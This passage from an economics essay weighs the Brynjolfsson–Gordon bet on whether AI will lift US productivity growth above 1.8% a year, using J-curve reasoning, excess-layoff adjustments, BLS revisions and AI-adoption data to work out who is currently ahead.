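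The starting point of the J-curve can also be moved. "The Productivity J-Curve" already looked for the effects of AI in 2018 and found them small but growing. One could now count from the release of ChatGPT instead.

The bet usefully sets a deadline, though that deadline may favor Gordon. In the version of the J-curve that Brynjolfsson and Li reproduce, official figures understate productivity growth most five to ten years after adoption, by as much as 1.75 percentage points a year, and the understatement ends after about fifteen years. This curve comes from a model, not from measured AI investment. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the understatement would end around 2037, eight years after the bet does. Brynjolfsson can therefore be right about the J-curve and still lose the bet. To win, he needs AI to move through the curve much faster, or to have started well before ChatGPT.

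The better test is to compare firms. On Brynjolfsson's account, companies that retrained staff and reorganized around AI early should pull ahead of similar companies that did not, and the lead should grow for several years, or about seven if the earlier research on computers is a guide. If the companies that reorganized in 2023 and 2024 have no lead by around 2031, delay becomes a poor explanation for the missing gains. The lead also has to last after they stop spending on the changeover, because the end of that spending can itself produce a jump in measured productivity, as the worked example shows.

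National figures are less useful because so much else affects them. Brynjolfsson already thinks the curve is turning upward, according to *Erik Brynjolfsson* (Barron's). His co-author Syverson is more cautious. He called AI "plausibly" the newest general-purpose technology and treated the size and duration of any speedup as open questions (Syverson, August 2026).

History shows that one technology can produce two booms. After electric motors and combustion engines came into use, US productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932, and then grew by 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. This pattern challenges Gordon's view, which treats 1995–2005 as the digital boom and expects no second one. But the country was also recovering from the Depression from 1933 to 1940, so motors and engines cannot account for all of the growth in those years.

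### AI that speeds up invention

Acemoglu and Penn Wharton both estimate how much cheaper AI makes existing work. Neither includes AI that helps people invent things, which Penn Wharton lists as a limitation. The omission matters because gains from invention behave differently over time from gains from cheaper work.

Making work cheaper raises the level of productivity once, as the light bulb did, and growth then returns to its old rate. In Penn Wharton's projection, AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and eventually fades to less than 0.04. Faster invention can raise the growth rate itself, because new products and methods keep arriving.

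Suppose output per hour would grow by 1.5% a year without AI, and AI raises that to 2%. The table compares a boost that ends after ten years with one that continues.

| Years from the start | Gain if the boost ends after ten years | Gain if the boost continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 16% |
| 50 | 5% | 28% |

For the first ten years the two cases are identical, so productivity figures from the 2020s cannot show which one the economy is in.

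In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI that improves research to the microscope, which made later discoveries easier. They call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention". Generative AI can sharpen imperfect images, fill gaps in data, and draft literature reviews and grant applications. Engineers can also test designs on simulated copies of a product or process before building anything.

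In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a shorter version published in spring 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI probably belongs in this class and will raise productivity growth. Their evidence for the research part is thin. AI-related patents rose by about 50%, but they had reached that level by 2019, before ChatGPT. On investor calls since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. These numbers show interest and activity, but give little indication of whether researchers are making more discoveries that raise output.

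The possible gain is still large compared with Acemoglu's estimate. If new ideas normally contribute one point of growth a year and AI makes research 20% more productive, that adds 0.2 points a year, about three times his estimate. But Gordon thinks ideas are getting harder to find and that each one now does less for productivity. If he is right, the extra 0.2 points would shrink unless AI kept improving research. He would have to show that the decline continues even when researchers have much better tools, and we can't determine that from past data on human researchers.

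Baily and colleagues, who thank Gordon for conversations, agree with him that the growth figures already include the contribution of older AI. They add that this contribution may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to replace it before it could raise growth.

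## The productivity figures and Gordon's position, late 2024 to 2026

*A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, which Gordon published with Sayed in October 2024, traces much of the weak growth of the 2010s to the way firms laid people off in the recession of 2008–09 and then slowly rehired them. US output per hour grew by only 1.1% a year in 2010–19, the slowest decade in records going back to 1889. The explanation has nothing to do with AI, but it makes Gordon's side of the bet look worse.

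### How layoffs distort productivity growth

Hiring and firing are expensive, so firms usually adjust staffing more slowly than sales change. When sales drop, they keep more people than they need for a while, and output per hour falls. In 2009 and 2020, however, firms cut far more hours than a drop in sales normally leads to. Gordon and Sayed call these cuts "excess layoffs".

Suppose 100 workers make 10 chairs each a week, or 1,000 in total. Orders fall to 900, and the owner panics and lays off 15 people. The remaining 85 make 10.6 chairs each, which raises measured productivity by 6%. Orders then recover to 1,000, the owner gradually rehires all 15, and output per worker falls back to 10. Measured productivity growth is very poor throughout the rehiring, even though the way the chairs are made hasn't changed.

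Actual productivity jumped by 6.6% in 2009, when manufacturing, construction and finance made most of the excess cuts, and then grew slowly in the 2010s. It jumped by 5.6% in 2020 and fell by 0.5% a year in 2021–22. Part of the 2020 jump occurred because service businesses with low output per hour shrank the most, which raised the national average even if no individual worker produced more.

Gordon and Sayed used a statistical model to estimate productivity growth without the layoffs and rehiring. Their estimate for 2010–19 is 1.9% a year instead of 1.1%, and they conclude that people had worried too much about "secular stagnation", a lasting slump in growth. This is surprisingly optimistic for Gordon, who had titled his New York Fed talk "A Skeptical View" eight months earlier.

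It also matters for the bet, which Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8%. If the economy's underlying rate is 1.9%, Gordon could lose even if AI contributes nothing. His stated reason for taking the bet was the 1.1% average of the 2010s, but that decade began just after the 2009 jump and so includes only the slow growth that followed, while the bet's decade includes both the 2020 jump and the slow growth after it.

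A rough check without the model is to add 2009 back in, which gives an average for 2009–19 of (6.6 + 10 × 1.1) / 11, or 1.6% a year. That is well above 1.1% but below the 1.8% line, so the claim that Gordon was already on course to lose depends on trusting the model.

Gordon and Sayed also use a different measure from the bet. They include farms, which hardly matters, and they average GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn from production. The bet uses the official nonfarm business series, which relies on GDP alone. Both measures give about 1.1% for the 2010s, but 1.9% is so close to 1.8% that even a small difference between the measures could matter.

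### Gordon's view in March 2025

In an interview with Marketplace five months after his paper with Sayed, Gordon said that AI was not going to be a revolution and called the excitement "greatly overblown". He doubted that AI could do a large enough share of work to change the national productivity figures much. He pointed to about 20 years of modest productivity gains despite smartphones and apps, which he said were minor inventions compared with replacing horses with trucks and trains with airplanes.

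Gordon ranks AI below both electricity and computers. Ranking it below computers is the bolder claim, because it would be wrong if AI only matched the productivity growth of 1995–2005.

Goldman Sachs expects generative AI to raise US productivity by 15% over ten years once most firms have adopted it. That is about 1.4 percentage points a year, close to the speedup of the computer boom. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs told Marketplace that AI's effect on the whole economy was still negligible.

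Gordon's paper with Sayed weakens his argument from the past 20 years. If rehiring held growth down by 0.8 points a year in the 2010s, that decade's slow growth is weaker evidence about the effects of smartphones, apps or early AI. Still, 1.9% is far below the 3.3% that Gordon and Sayed report for 1996–2004, so his ranking of computers above smartphones still holds.

Gordon told Marketplace he would be "happy for the economy if AI surprises me". His 2026 work with Ryu deals with manufacturing and robots. The March 2025 interview is his latest known statement on generative AI as a whole, and how he interprets the growth figures published since then is unknown.

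### The official figures and the score of the bet

The table gives growth in nonfarm business output per hour. The figures for 2021–24 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026). For 2020, the table uses Gordon and Sayed's measure instead.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.6% |
| 2021 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | -1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
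| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 2.1% |

(The official figures compare the average for one year with the average for the year before. Some of the 2020 jump therefore shows up in 2021, which is why that year looks better here than in Gordon and Sayed's account.)

The bureau has revised these figures both up and down. It first estimated 2024 growth at 2.7% and later raised the estimate to 3.0%. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it first published an annualized rate of 2.8%, then cut it to 1.8%, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported. That cut also lowered the estimate for 2025 as a whole from 2.2% to 2.1%.

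The latest figures, from November 5, show that US output per hour rose at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The bureau also raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5% from the fourth quarter of 2007 to the fourth quarter of 2019.

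Brynjolfsson is therefore ahead. The bet covers 40 quarters of growth, of which 27 are over, at an average annual rate of 2.2%. For the whole decade to average exactly 1.8%, the remaining 13 quarters would need to average:

(40 × 1.8 − 27 × 2.2) / 13 = 0.97% a year

Gordon wins only if growth from now to the end of 2029 is about 1% or less. Because the 2.2% is rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%.

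| Growth over the last 13 quarters | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.65% | Gordon |
| 1.1%, as in 2010–19 | 1.84% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5%, as in 2007–19 | 1.97% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.9%, Gordon and Sayed's estimate | 2.10% | Brynjolfsson |

So even a return to the slowest decade on record would probably hand Brynjolfsson a narrow win.

A downward revision could still help Gordon win. In March 2026 the bureau raised its estimate of average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% in a single release, mainly because it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated. If a later revision lowered the average to 2.0%, Gordon would win if growth over the remaining quarters was 1.4% or less.

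A long slump in productivity growth would also win Gordon the bet, but his own theory implies that one is less likely. He and Sayed explain the weak growth of 2010–16 and 2021–22 largely by firms rehiring people they should not have laid off. Layoffs are currently low, so firms have no such workers to rehire. If a recession with excess layoffs came in 2029, the jump in productivity would count toward the bet, while most of the slow growth from rehiring would come after the bet ended.

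Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% since 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Brynjolfsson is winning without a boom, because growth has returned to normal after an unusually bad decade. That is much less than the best decade in US history, which he had told Congress was possible.

### Has AI caused the faster growth?

Brynjolfsson thinks AI is already part of the explanation. In a Financial Times article in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he attributed the acceleration to the J-curve, with firms starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. He noted that the government had revised job growth down by about 403,000 while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, which implies more output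 per worker.

The first piece has held up, since the bureau did lower its count of hours. But 403,000 jobs are only about a quarter of 1% of US payrolls, too few to turn ordinary growth into a boom. The revised figures undercut the second piece, because they put nonfarm business output growth in that quarter at a rate of only 1.5%. Productivity growth for 2025 is now 2.1%, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

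The annual pattern doesn't fit his account well either. Productivity growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024, although more people were using AI. If AI had just begun to raise productivity, growth should have picked up, though one year's slowdown proves little in such noisy data.

Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory in the wager, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by his friend and co-author McAfee. The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

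Data from the technology industry provide some support for his view. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown thinks the earlier job cuts mostly corrected overhiring in the pandemic, but because the cuts continued while the industry boomed, he concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". That is plausible for programming, but the industry also sells AI, and booming sales of AI services would raise its output per worker even if its staff worked exactly as before.

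The evidence that fits Brynjolfsson's view least well comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which tries to remove the effect of working people and machines harder. If a short-staffed restaurant serves more meals because the waiters skip their breaks, output per hour rises without any better technology. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that adjusted labor productivity grew by 0.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. He compares this with an official figure of 1.8%, which is an annualized rate for a single quarter. The official figure for the full year was 2.5%, so the gap is wider than he suggests.

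Taken literally, the adjusted figure means there was almost no underlying improvement in 2025, which seems too strong. The bank has to estimate effort because nobody can observe it directly across a whole economy, and one year's estimate can be well off. Effort also can't keep rising for years. If official growth stays above 2% through 2027 and the adjusted series still shows almost none, the error will more likely be in the adjustment than in the official figures.

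The labor market in 2026 gives some reason to take the adjustment seriously, though. In the third quarter, output rose at a rate of 3.7% while hours rose by only 0.1%. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics links the slow growth in hours to weak hiring and a barely growing labor force. Gordon and Sayed argue that productivity jumps whenever output rises before firms have hired, and that its growth slows once they do. Some of the 3.6% productivity growth may therefore be temporary. It could last longer than usual if firms can't find people to hire, or if they have decided that AI lets them manage without hiring.

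One of Brynjolfsson's original reasons for optimism was that a tight labor market would raise wages and push employers to save on staff. Wages don't seem to be putting that pressure on employers now. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and inflation-adjusted hourly compensation rose only 1.0% over the year, about half as fast as productivity.

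In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree with Gordon that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI. But they think AI is likely to have "large and persistent productivity effects" eventually, which is closer to Brynjolfsson's view. Syverson, Brynjolfsson's co-author, is less sure about the future.

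AI may also be raising growth through construction. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centers, which adds to GDP before anyone uses them to work faster. This spending could also raise output per hour if data-center projects need less labor per dollar of output than the rest of the economy. These gains would last only as long as the building boom, unless the computing power turned out to be useful.

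In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity boost to its baseline forecast for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that forecasters are counting on these gains to offset the cost of trade barriers and immigration limits, and that those policies will be much more expensive if the gains don't arrive. Gordon made a similar complaint about budget forecasts in 2023.

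### How widely people use AI at work

Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues estimated that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The estimate appears in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, The Nightly's reprint of an Economist article. Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found a smaller rise over about the same period, from roughly 30% to 36%. Only about 13% of working-age adults used generative AI every day.

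Use among firms is also limited. In early 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that only about 6% of US companies were using AI, according to Marketplace. Carollo and colleagues found in 2026 that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, compares the situation with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The computer boom came in the 1990s. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because productivity has grown at a respectable rate in the 2020s and the puzzle is how much of that growth to credit to AI.

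The share of daily users allows a rough estimate of AI's contribution. If 13% of workers use AI every day, the same share as among working-age adults, and each gets 10% more done per hour while nobody else gains anything, national output per hour would be 1.3% higher than without AI. That is generous compared with Acemoglu's forecast, which implies a gain of only about 1% over a decade. Spread over the 27 quarters of the bet so far, 1.3% is about 0.2 percentage points a year. Without that contribution, growth would have averaged about 2.0%, and Brynjolfsson would still be ahead.
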